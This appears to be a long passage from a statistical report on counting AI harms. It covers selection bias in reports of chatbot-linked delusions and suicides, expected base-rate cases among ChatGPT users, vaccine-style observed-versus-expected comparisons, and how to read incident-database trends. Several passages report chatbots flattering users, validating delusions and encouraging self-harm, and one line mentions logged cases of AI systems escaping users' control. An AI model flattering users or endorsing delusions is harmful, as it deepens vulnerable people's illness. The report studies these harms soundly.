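The largest gap, 53.9 percentage points, is on isolation. Relatives are well placed to notice that somebody has stopped talking to the family, but they also did not have to think of isolation themselves. The form for relatives and friends has a question about whether the person withdrew from real-world relationships, and it lists isolation again among the harms to tick.

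People who have lost insight no longer recognise that their beliefs may be symptoms of illness, so they are unlikely to report anything. Morrin and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the gap, and add that relatives may write about more severe or conspicuous cases. The recovery figures fit the first explanation quite well. All eight recoveries were in first-hand reports, while continuing symptoms appeared in 26.7 per cent of second-hand reports and 6.3 per cent of first-hand ones. Many people can probably describe a spiral only once they are coming out of it. People still in one enter the collection mainly through someone else's report, which is the only way to include those who have died.

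Relatives also miss things. They rarely see the conversation, which probably explains why only one of the 90 relatives described a chatbot that encouraged harm. They were about twice as likely as users to mention very long sessions (31.1 per cent against 14.7), but users were far more likely to describe use they could not control (21.1 per cent against 4.4).

Judgments about first presentation are the least reliable. The raters agreed on 74.1 per cent of the reports, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.35. Both groups reported hospital admission at nearly the same rate, and the raters agreed on it fairly well. An admission is a definite event that the patient and the family both know about, so the share of reports that mention one depends much less on who fills in the form.

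The project also referred 12 of the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. The logs and the 185 reports both indicate that chatbots validate delusions, but they draw partly on the same pool of volunteers.

### Did most of them have no history of mental illness?

The Guardian reported in March 2026 that more than 60 per cent of the Human Line Project's members had no history of mental illness. The claim matters because it suggests that chatbots endanger people who would otherwise seem at little risk.

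Morrin and colleagues found an earlier psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4 per cent of the 185 reports. This is much weaker evidence than it may seem that the people in the other 67.6 per cent had none, because the form for second-hand reports never asked about diagnoses. Eight relatives or friends mentioned one unprompted, which is 8.9 per cent of the second-hand reports, whereas 54.7 per cent of the first-hand reports stated one.

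The figure of 67.6 per cent is therefore the highest possible share without a diagnosis, and the true share could be much lower. At most 43 of the 95 people who reported for themselves, or about 45 per cent, had no diagnosis. If the same proportion applied to the 90 people in the second-hand reports, the share for the whole group would also be no more than about 45 per cent. For it to exceed 60 per cent, at least 69 of those 90 people would need to have had no diagnosis. That is possible, but it can't be established from the form. Some people are also ill for years without a diagnosis, so the share with no history of illness would be lower still.

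The missing question also weakens the figures on first presentation, because a rater can't judge whether an illness is someone's first without knowing about earlier ones. The 58.9 per cent figure for second-hand reports comes from accounts whose writers were not asked about earlier illnesses.

The press claim and the study may not describe the same people. The claim is about the group's members, who include relatives and friends, so it matters whether the percentage counts them. The study is about people whom somebody described on a form, whether or not they ever joined the group. The group had around 200 members in January 2026, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* later gave a figure of about 400.

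The counts of the most serious outcomes also differ. According to press reports, the project's cases include 15 suicides and 90 hospital admissions, whereas the study found four suicides and 39 admissions. Morrin and colleagues do not discuss the press figures, and the reason for the difference is unknown. For now, the study's figures are better to cite because Morrin and colleagues state which responses they included and how the raters coded them. These figures are still counts of unverified accounts, and neither they nor the press figures can be used to calculate a rate of suicide or hospital admission among chatbot users.

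### Workers and children

Labour harms are hard to capture at several stages of selection. Someone who loses work to an AI system may know only that their contract was not renewed, and a fall in wages across an occupation has no specific date or single victim. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined how well the two large databases cover such harms.

The AI Incident Database held 721 incidents in August 2024 and had no direct way to pick out those involving workers. Ledford searched its news reports for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace", and then read the results. Of the roughly 126 incidents found, 57 concerned AI's effects on people's work, which is about 8 per cent of the database. "Scheduling" returned only six incidents, all relevant, while "compensation" returned 33, two thirds of which were about something else. "Worker death" found eight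 of the 57 and "unemployment" found four, although the replacement of workers by machines is one of the most familiar fears about AI. News outlets report workers' deaths but don't usually report the gradual disappearance of a job.

A harm can therefore pass all six filters, and an official who searches for it can still fail to find it. Much also depends on how journalists frame the story. Ledford found that one article could treat labour as the main issue while another about the same incident barely mentioned it.

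The OECD's monitor has a label for affected workers, which it applies both to people whose work AI replaces and to people who build AI systems. Using the monitor, Ledford found 600 incidents, with 6,744 news reports, in the United States from January 2023 to August 2024. The monitor classed 35 per cent of the incidents involving workers as future threats, compared with 25 per cent of all its incidents. In arts and entertainment, the share for workers was 70 per cent. The Hollywood strikes took place in this period, and actors and screenwriters attract reporters more easily than warehouse staff do. Ledford warns that reliance on news probably gives entertainment too much weight compared with other industries.

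Ledford had no independent count of labour harms to compare with these numbers, so the study can't show how many are missing. It does show that 57 and 600 are poor measures of how much AI harms workers, because they depend heavily on search terms, labels and press interest.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents in which a child suffered harm or plausibly could have. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none of the records contains a child's own account.

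The team gave each incident one code for harm to an individual child and another for harm to wider society. The largest group of individual harms was to children's dignity and identity, with 475 incidents. It included 316 cases of sexualisation, such as the fake nude images that pupils at a Spanish school made of their classmates in 2023. Psychological harm came next with 409 incidents, of which 79 involved addiction or compulsive use. The coders agreed on the harm categories only well enough to support tentative conclusions.

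A fake nude image has a victim, a culprit and often a police investigation, all of which may be missing when a child comes to prefer a chatbot to friends. Jiao and colleagues therefore warn that their ranking describes the harms that reach the public, and that dependence and subtle persuasion are probably more common than their data suggest.

Children can sometimes report for themselves if they have a way to do it. In Morrin and colleagues' sample, 12 of the 95 first-hand reports concerned people under 18, but only one of the 90 second-hand reports did. Parents may not know what their children discuss with chatbots, although the numbers are too small to establish this. A register that relied on parents would have missed nearly all of these cases, and one that relied on newspapers would probably have missed more.

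### Low counts and distorted proportions

Some selection biases only make the count too low. Others also change the proportions between kinds of harm, which causes more trouble. For any two kinds of harm, A and B:

entries for A / entries for B = (harms of kind A / harms of kind B) × (reporting probability of A / reporting probability of B)

If both kinds of harm are equally likely to be reported, the last ratio is 1 and drops out. A database that recorded one in a hundred cases of every kind of harm would badly undercount the totals but still show which kinds were most common. If it instead recorded one in six acute harms and almost no slow ones, it could rank them in the wrong order, and collecting more cases in the same way would not correct this.

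A count that is too low can still support several conclusions. One well-documented case shows that a harm occurs. The total also gives a minimum, which is how Mengesha and colleagues use database entries when they estimate harm. The minimum is valid only if the entries are genuine and separate, so an analyst has to remove duplicates and composite entries first. Comparisons over time are also valid if the probability of reporting stays the same, but it may rise when publicity brings more people forward.

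Distorted proportions don't change the minimum number of cases that the reports establish, but they make rankings, percentages and comparisons between products less reliable. In Morrin and colleagues' study, for example, the overall figure for isolation is 56.8 per cent because the sample happened to contain about as many first-hand as second-hand reports. With the same rates in each group, the figure would have been 41 per cent if four fifths of the reports had been first-hand, and 74 per cent if four fifths had been second-hand. The figure for hospital admission would have stayed between 20 and 22 per cent in either case.

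Some of the study's other findings are similarly fragile. Morrin and colleagues report that grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones and suggest that flattery by chatbots might be responsible. But nearly all of the difference comes from relatives and friends, who described grandiose beliefs in 41 cases and persecutory ones in 23. In first-hand reports the numbers were 19 and 17. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, but it appeared in only one more report than creativity and leisure (37 to 36), and the order was reversed among first-hand reporters.

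Comparisons between companies are weaker still. ChatGPT appeared in 68.1 per cent of the reports, which Morrin and colleagues say may simply reflect its market share. The second-hand form also had a tick box for ChatGPT, while relatives had to write in Claude, Gemini or Grok under "other". The reports show that harm can follow the use of several companies' products, but not which product is the most dangerous.

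A ranking can still be informative if the gap is very large. One can test this by working out how much reporting probabilities would have to differ to reverse the ranking. Jiao and colleagues found four times as many cases of sexualisation as of addiction or compulsive use. If a fake nude image is more than four times as likely to reach a database as a child's compulsive use of an app, compulsive use is the more common harm. A difference that large is easy to believe, so the data do not show which harm is more common. They are still a good reason to act against fake nude images, because 316 reported cases are serious however many other harms went unreported.

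A count of zero is the least informative. Jiao and colleagues' codebook has a code for desensitisation, in which a child gradually stops reacting to disturbing material, but they found no incidents that fit it. In the invented example, 1,000 slow harms produce an average of 0.6 entries, so the database would contain none of them more often than not.

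## How many such cases would occur without AI

Some of the cases in these collections would have happened without chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every week, and in any group that large some people kill themselves, become psychotic, lose their jobs or divorce. Many of them will have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand, much as they will have used a search engine. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) similarly argues that mental distress exists in every society, so a growing user base will include some of it. The argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it is sound, and anyone can roughly estimate how many cases it covers.

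### Users, base rates and windows

The expected number of cases is the number that would occur among a product's users if the product had no effect on them:

expected cases = users × base rate × length of window

The window is the period in which a case counts as having followed use of the product. For a yearly total, it is one year.

ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and 1.2 billion in September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). These figures may count some people more than once. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, researchers who studied the company's data in 2025 counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts could count twice. 900 million is a reasonable, slightly cautious figure for 2026 as a whole.

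For suicide, WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021*, from the World Health Organization, estimates that 727,000 people killed themselves that year. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the corresponding rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's users have the same rate as everyone else:

900,000,000 × 8.9 / 100,000 × 1 year ≈ 80,000 suicides

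*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) combined 44 estimates of how many adults under 65 have a first episode of psychosis. The pooled rate was 26.6 per 100,000 a year, which gives about 239,000 first episodes a year among 900 million users. On an average day, about 220 ChatGPT users would kill themselves and about 660 would become psychotic for the first time, even if the chatbot harmed nobody. With 1.2 billion users, the yearly totals would be 107,000 suicides and 319,000 first episodes.

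These totals depend heavily on who the users are. The table shows what they would be if all 900 million users had the rate of one particular group. The suicide rates for Lesotho and the Eastern Mediterranean are WHO figures, reported in the Sunday Times' *South Africa has fourth-highest suicide rate in Africa, the WHO says* (2026) and Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). The American suicide rates are for 2024 and come from Becker's Behavioral Health's *US suicide rate declines 2%*. The psychosis rates all come from Jongsma and colleagues' review.

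| Outcome and group | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide, Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 36,000 |
| Suicide, world | 8.9 | 80,000 |
| Suicide, United States | 13.7 | 123,000 |
| Suicide, United States, ages 15–34 | 15.2 | 137,000 |
| Suicide, Lesotho | 36.7 | 330,000 |
| First psychosis, ages 60–64 | 5.5 | 50,000 |
| First psychosis, Santiago, Spain | 6.3 | 57,000 |
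| First psychosis, pooled rate | 26.6 | 239,000 |
| First psychosis, ages 18–24 | 44.2 | 398,000 |
| First psychosis, United States | 90.0 | 810,000 |

ChatGPT's users are probably younger than the general adult population. Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of all adults' messages in July 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025), though this is a share of messages, not people. Young American adults die by suicide at about the same rate as older ones, but young adults are much more likely to develop psychosis, so the estimate of 239,000 first episodes may well be too low. The suicide total is probably also too low, because WHO's rate covers the whole population, including young children, who almost never kill themselves and seldom have a ChatGPT account.

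Differences in how studies find cases explain at least part of the fifteenfold gap between Santiago and the United States. Jongsma and colleagues found that, for psychoses such as schizophrenia, studies that used population registers reported rates almost ten times as high as studies that counted people when they first contacted a service. A fair comparison therefore has to identify cases among chatbot users in the same way as the study that supplied the base rate. A relative's report on a web form that somebody has delusions is not equivalent to a psychiatrist's diagnosis of a first episode.

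Fewer coincidences would occur in a shorter window or under a stricter definition of use. In a single week, about 1,500 users would die by suicide and 4,600 would have a first psychotic episode. Suppose that only 1 per cent of the 900 million users have the hours-long conversations that appear in reports of spirals. At ordinary base rates, about 800 of those nine million people would die by suicide in a year and 2,400 would have a first psychotic episode. That is still many more cases than the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Heavy users may also be lonelier or sleep worse than other people, in which case their base rates would be higher even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

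### Observed and expected cases in vaccine safety

Vaccine safety researchers have long faced the same problem. When a country vaccinates millions of people in a few months, some will have a stroke within a fortnight by chance. Researchers choose one diagnosis and one window, such as 14 days after the injection, and count the cases that doctors report. They calculate how many cases to expect by multiplying the number of vaccinated people in each age group by that group's usual rate of the diagnosis and by the length of the window. If the count is well above the expected number, they have a signal, which is a reason to investigate further.

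The European Medicines Agency made such a comparison in March 2021, after reports of blood clots in people who had received AstraZeneca's covid vaccine. Reports of clots of all kinds were no more frequent than expected. But among people under 50, the agency expected 1.35 cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain within 14 days of vaccination, and it had received reports of 12. Regulators later listed this kind of clotting, combined with low blood platelets, as a very rare side effect. The excess was too small to notice among all clots, but obvious when the agency looked at one rare diagnosis in one age group.

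Because some cases go unreported, a high count is stronger evidence of harm than a low count is of safety. Twelve reports against 1.35 expected cases were alarming because any unreported cases would have made the excess larger. A single report to the agency would have been only weak reassurance, since doctors might have failed to report other cases.

Comparing the observed number of cases with the number expected anyway is much harder for chatbots than for vaccines. Clinics record the date of each vaccination, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day is always within 14 days of a conversation, and no public register shows who uses one heavily. Nobody has a complete count of observed cases either, because coroners and hospitals don't routinely record whether a person used a chatbot.

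### Too few reports to show an excess or rule one out

According to press reports, the Human Line Project has recorded 15 cases of suicide. If the group heard of only one in every 5,300 suicides among ChatGPT users, it would hear of about 15 a year even if the chatbot had caused none of them. The true proportion could be lower, since few families would think of contacting an AI support group about a death that seemed unconnected with AI. But nobody has measured it, so 15 reports, or even 50, cannot establish that suicide is more common among users than it would have been without the chatbot.

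Comparing the 15 reported deaths with the 80,000 expected ones also can't show that ChatGPT is safe, because the expected number covers every death and the reported number covers only those that reached the group. The comparison would lead to the absurd conclusion that ChatGPT prevents more than 99.9 per cent of its users' suicides.

A serious harm could go undetected even with complete records. Suppose chatbots cause one additional first episode of psychosis a year for every 100,000 users. Among 900 million users, that would be 9,000 people a year, but it would raise the pooled rate only from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000. Jongsma and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with their data, runs from 22.0 to 31.7. For the same users, that range corresponds to 198,000 to 285,000 expected cases a year, so an additional 9,000 would not be noticeable.

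If chatbots caused 500 American suicides a year, national suicide statistics would not reveal it, because the yearly totals vary by more than that. *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, shows that the American rate moved between 13.5 and 14.2 per 100,000 from 2018 to 2023. The gap between the lowest and highest years is about 5 per cent, or some 2,400 deaths a year.

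The American suicide rate then fell to 13.7 in 2024, and the rate for people aged 15 to 34 fell from 15.9 to 15.2, while chatbots were becoming more popular. This is some evidence against a very large effect in that year. It is only weak evidence against a smaller one, because other causes of suicide may have declined at the same time. The figures also don't cover 2025, when OpenAI released its overly flattering update to GPT-4o and most of the well-known spirals took place.

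Totals also show only the net effect. If a chatbot drove 1,000 people to suicide and talked another 1,000 out of it, the observed number would equal the expected number. A regulator might still want to prevent the deaths it caused, particularly if the company could do so while still helping the others.

A better comparison would be as narrow as the one that revealed the vaccine's side effect. Suppose researchers could identify 100,000 people aged 18 to 24 who had just begun using a chatbot for several hours a day, and follow their medical records for four weeks. At the usual rate for that age, they would expect 3.4 first episodes of psychosis. If they found 12, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce at least that many in fewer than one in a thousand such studies. They would still have to find out whether some of these people had begun using the chatbot heavily because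 they were already becoming ill.

### The "Chinese robber" argument

Scott Alexander's blog post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) illustrates the general problem. Suppose someone wants to persuade the public that Chinese people are thieves. China has more than a billion inhabitants, so even if only one in a thousand is a robber, there are over a million true stories to tell. A newspaper could print one every day for centuries without showing whether robbery is more common in China than elsewhere. The post makes the same point with real scandals about cardiologists, a profession large enough to produce many scandals whether or not its members behave worse than other people.

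A journalist who looks for 20 tragic stories among 900 million chatbot users will almost certainly find them, whether chatbots are dangerous or harmless. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the existence of the stories should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger. The same is true of 20 stories about people whose lives a chatbot saved.

The argument that many such cases would occur without AI is a good reply to anyone who infers a high rate of harm from a long list of cases, but a poor one to someone who wants the company to change its product, because a low rate can still mean many victims. If a chatbot with 900 million users caused the death of one user in a million each year, 900 people would die. A change that prevented half of those deaths would save 450 lives a year. If it cost little, nobody would need to show that chatbot users die more often than other people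 before making it.

The analogy also fails on causation. Being Chinese doesn't make anyone a robber, but a conversation with a chatbot may contribute to a death, and a company can change how its chatbot replies. Such changes may even prevent some of the expected deaths, since a person who was suicidal before opening the app might live if the chatbot persuaded them to call a friend or a crisis line. WHO says there may be more than 20 suicide attempts for each adult who dies by suicide, which would mean roughly 1.6 million attempts a year among 900 million users. Even if chatbots caused none of these attempts, their responses to the people involved would matter a great deal.

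Alexander's argument is about stories whose only information is that a member of a large group did something bad. Many reports about chatbots include more detail, some of which is hard to explain by chance.

### What coincidence does not explain

In many reports, the person's delusions come from their chats with a chatbot. If the chatbot use and the illness were unrelated, the delusions should be about the usual subjects, such as the neighbours or the police. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the journalist Kashmir Hill on users who broke with reality, "convinced that what the chatbot was saying was true". The most common delusion in Morrin and colleagues' reports was that the AI was conscious. This is strong evidence that the conversations affected what these people believed, but weaker evidence that they would otherwise have stayed well, because people with psychosis have long incorporated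 the technology around them, including radio and television, into their delusions.

Coincidence also poorly explains logs in which the chatbot endorses a delusion or a plan for suicide and the user then acts on it, unless the chatbot encourages nearly everyone in this way. Most people who happened to fall ill while using ChatGPT would leave logs full of recipes, homework and work emails. Some would also have written about their distress, so a log that only mentions suicide is not surprising. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

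A higher rate of harm among heavier users would also be evidence against coincidence, but only if researchers measure it correctly. Somebody who chats for eight hours a day is more likely to fall ill within an hour of a conversation than somebody who chats for ten minutes, even if the chatbot has no effect. Researchers should instead compare the yearly rates of illness in heavy and light users. Even if heavy users have a higher rate, their heavy use may be an early symptom of the illness, so it would help to know whether the use or the illness began first.

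Illness cannot so easily explain a difference in case rates between versions of the same chatbot. When a company switches most of its users to another model at once, their health doesn't suddenly change. If cases per user then fall sharply, the change of model is a more likely cause than a change in the users.

In OpenAI's tests, clinicians found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. On a separate automated test, 92 per cent of the updated model's replies met the company's standards, compared with 27 per cent for the GPT-5 model it replaced. OpenAI designed these tests, chose conversations likely to provoke bad replies and measured the replies rather than their effects on users. If such replies contribute to illness, the results are a reason to expect fewer cases per user after the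 update.

Nobody outside OpenAI can readily check whether some versions of ChatGPT lead to more cases than others. GPT-4o produced most of the conversations in Moore and colleagues' 19 logs, but it was also ChatGPT's default model for more than a year, so it would probably appear most often even if the illnesses were coincidental. Some users also kept using it after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, and those most attached to it may have been more vulnerable than the rest. To compare the versions fairly, researchers would need to know how many people used each one, how heavily they used it and, as far as possible, when each person became ill.

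## Why rising counts do not measure rising danger

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The main objection to reading this 55 per cent rise as a rise in danger comes from Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, who said that closer media scrutiny explains part of the increase (Booth, 2026). Some news outlets still treat the rise as evidence of growing danger. TechRound (2026) reported that recorded AI harm had reached a new level, citing a slightly lower 2025 total of 346. Booth's own TIME article, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, begins by saying that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer, and cites the database's rising totals in support.

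The two totals for 2025 differ because editors keep adding incidents from past years to the database, a practice noted in Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). The latest year is usually the least complete, which makes growth look too small, though other flaws can make it look much too large.

### Three factors in every count

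If every entry describes one genuine harm and no harm has two entries, then:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × reporting probability

Harm per use is the average number of harms in one unit of exposure, such as a conversation or a mile. Doubling any of the three factors doubles the count. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in its first year, and one in 100,000 of them harms somebody. That makes 100 harms, and if a tenth of them reach a database, the database gains 10 entries. The table shows four possible second years, each producing 20 entries.

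| What happens in the second year | Conversations | Harms per 100,000 | Harms | Reporting probability | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use doubles | 20 million | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| The chatbot becomes twice as dangerous | 10 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Reporting doubles | 10 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Use triples, danger halves, reporting rises by a third | 30 million | 0.5 | 150 | 13.3% | 20 |

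"Danger" can mean the risk in each conversation or the total number of people harmed, and the number of entries in a database measures neither. The risk can fall while the total rises. If the number of conversations triples and the risk in each one halves, 50 percent more people are harmed. A crisis line would want to know the total, whereas an engineer deciding whether a new safeguard works needs the risk per conversation.

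Sorting the entries by type doesn't separate changes in harm from changes in reporting. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Discrimination may have become rarer, or reporters may have shifted their attention to deepfake scams. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, part of its incident tracker, advises readers to treat its trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them.

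### Publicity brings old cases forward

Stimulated reporting can make a harm more likely to enter a database in several ways at once. After a news story, someone who had blamed only themselves for a breakdown learns that chatbots may play a part. A relative learns that a support group exists and how to contact it. Editors assign more stories because readers are interested, which gives the databases more articles to index. The man in upstate New York was already in a spiral when he recognised himself in the article about Allan Brooks, so his report raised the count without any increase in harm.

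One check is to compare the dates of the events with the dates of the reports. If a support group receives 20 accounts in the month after a newspaper story, and 12 concern events from the year before, those 12 can't be used to tell whether harm has increased this month. This difference isn't visible in counts of new entries. The AI Incident Database added 108 incident numbers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton, and 148 between May and July, but those are the months when editors created the entries. Sorting by event date removes only part of the effect, because publicity also makes people more likely to report recent harms.

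Media attention to a type of incident can also fade. Chatbots inventing legal cases made news in 2023 but get little coverage now. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Some of the growth in the OECD monitor's incident counts may therefore reflect the growth of AI coverage overall, though incidents' share of the news does not measure the rate of harm either.

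### Dividing incidents by use

An obvious correction is to divide incidents by usage. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried this for generative AI from 2023 to 2025 in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic. The companies' disclosures cover such things as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text the models process, and business spending.

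From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose to 3.8 times its starting level and the usage index rose to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent. The researchers recalculated this ratio with each series left out in turn, and it fell every time, by between 69 and 89 per cent.

This is good evidence that incidents grew more slowly than use, but much weaker evidence that AI became safer. Dividing by use removes exposure from the count and leaves the product of the other two factors. If the reporting probability had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, the ratio would have fallen by 80 per cent with no improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater attention to AI. The company disclosures may err in the other direction, because a company that looks harder for abuse finds more of it, and a banned account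 may be a harm prevented. Leaving out one series at a time doesn't rule out a fall in reporting, since lawsuits and news stories could both have become less likely per harm.

### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues take a different approach, which uses incident databases only to set a minimum and looks elsewhere for the actual trend. An analyst begins with a "monitoring question" in four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. Their main example asks:

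- Subject: among conversations between US users and chatbots,
- Opportunity: in which users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm,
- Risk event: in how many does the chatbot encourage these or fail to discourage them,
- Timeframe: per calendar year?

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best evidence available for each. The evidence is graded in four tiers. In Tier 1, an authoritative source, such as a crash register, measures the quantity directly. In Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, and in Tier 3, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate, which is Tier 4. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

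There was no Tier 1 source for chatbots and self-harm. The table shows what the researchers found in the databases and what they estimated from Tier 2 evidence.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harms assigned to those 12 or fewer entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
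| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |

A search of the OECD monitor shows an almost tenfold rise in entries, but most of the 77 entries were duplicates or composites. Removing them left three cases, compared with one the year before, and those numbers are too small to establish a trend.

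Composite entries distorted the other database's count even more. A language model estimated how many harms each entry covered, so that a case with many victims would not count the same as a case with one. Of the 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which a chatbot had given bad replies, and three were composite entries. Two of the composites account for nearly all of the jump from 2 harms to between 10,014 and 110,025. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters apparently designed to promote harm.

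OpenAI's statement was about what users wrote, while the monitoring question is about how chatbots replied. Most of those users may have received a decent answer, so the range that Mengesha and colleagues present as a lower bound is not a safe minimum. Their software is also meant to abstain when a database has fewer than three matches in either year, and there were only two in 2024.

A composite entry can also distort a count in the other direction. When a British monitoring project logged more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July 2026, the OECD's monitor recorded them all as one entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). A count of entries gives those cases the same weight as a single crash. An analyst who counts harms instead would add more than 300, some of which may already have their own entries.

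The researchers calculated the estimates in millions separately. They first estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, the share of its users who were American, and its share of web traffic to chatbots. This gave 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then multiplied these numbers by 0.15 per cent, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal intent. Finally, they multiplied the resulting number of conversations by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests, which was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

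Exposure tripled while harmful conversations rose by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but gives the right answer. The share of these conversations with a harmful reply fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent, even though the number with one rose by 1.6 million.

The framework calls a harm "Escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "Mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. If exposure is falling, the harm is "Concentrating" when harm per exposure is rising and "Receding" when harm per exposure is falling too. Chatbots and self-harm came out as Mitigating, which could mislead readers because the problem's total is growing. The researchers warn that the label has to be read alongside the absolute numbers.

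They also gave each label a probability. They assumed that the true amount of harm was probably within a factor of 2 of each estimate and the true exposure within a factor of 1.5, then drew many random values from those ranges and classified each draw. This gave probabilities of 58.6 per cent for Mitigating, 9.8 per cent for Escalating and 31.6 per cent for Unclassifiable. Most of the Unclassifiable share comes from a deliberate penalty for disagreement among the draws. With these inputs, harm per exposure falls in roughly 82 per cent of draws and rises in roughly 14 per cent, and they counted only the difference, about 68 per cent, as classifiable.

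### How far the estimate depends on OpenAI's tests

These probabilities are less informative than they look. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's share of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure just gives back that share, averaged over each year. An error in the number of users would change the totals in the millions but hardly affect the trend, and the incident reports were not used to calculate it. The trend is accurate only if a drop from 60 to 8 per cent in OpenAI's own tests describes what happened to users.

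OpenAI says that its deliberately difficult test conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, so the totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high, perhaps by a lot. If bad replies were 100 times rarer in ordinary conversations in both years, the totals would be 24,000 and 40,000, and harm per exposure would still have fallen to 55% of its earlier level.

OpenAI's tests give the wrong trend if the new models improved mainly on the kind of conversation they cover. Suppose that 1 per cent of conversations about suicide are as hard as those in the tests. If the rate of bad replies fell from 60 to 8 per cent in those conversations and stayed at 1 per cent in the rest, the overall rate would fall only from 1.59 to 1.07 per cent. That is a reduction of about a third, whereas the tests would show a reduction of 87 per cent. The overall rate could even have risen if the update had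 made the other conversations slightly worse.

Assuming that other companies' chatbots fail as often as ChatGPT introduces less error than one might expect. ChatGPT had around 60 per cent of chatbot web traffic by the end of 2025. If every chatbot started at 60 per cent bad replies and ChatGPT's competitors made no progress, the overall share in 2025 would be about 44 per cent, still a clear fall. The competitors would have had to give bad replies every time to cancel ChatGPT's improvement. However, this calculation assumes that they started at the same level as ChatGPT, and nobody has published figures that would show whether they did. Averages can also hide a group that is doing badly. Character.AI, whose role-playing chatbots are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025.

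The case study shows convincingly that a tenfold rise in database entries does not prove chatbots became more dangerous. Its evidence that they became safer is much weaker, because it comes only from one company's tests.

### Crashes per million miles

Both parts of the calculation are available for self-driving cars. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes if the automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. The rule covers crashes that kill someone or put them in hospital, deploy an airbag, require a tow truck, involve a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or cause specified property damage. A company can't leave out one of these crashes because it is dull or embarrassing. If companies comply, the reporting probability is close to 1 and can be left out of the equation.

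In an appendix, Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Miles driven rose faster, from about 57 million to about 187 million, so the crash rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The classifier assigns a probability of 91 per cent to Mitigating here.

The 2025 mileage is the weak part of the estimate, because the researchers had to extrapolate it. They scaled up the published mileage of Waymo, the largest American operator, using an estimate of its share of the industry. That estimate was the average of Waymo's share of the miles (49 per cent) and its share of the crash reports (68 per cent). Using either number alone would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below 9.4, so the conclusion holds even if the mileage estimate is fairly far off. The regulator's records also contain some duplicates, because two companies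 may report the same crash.

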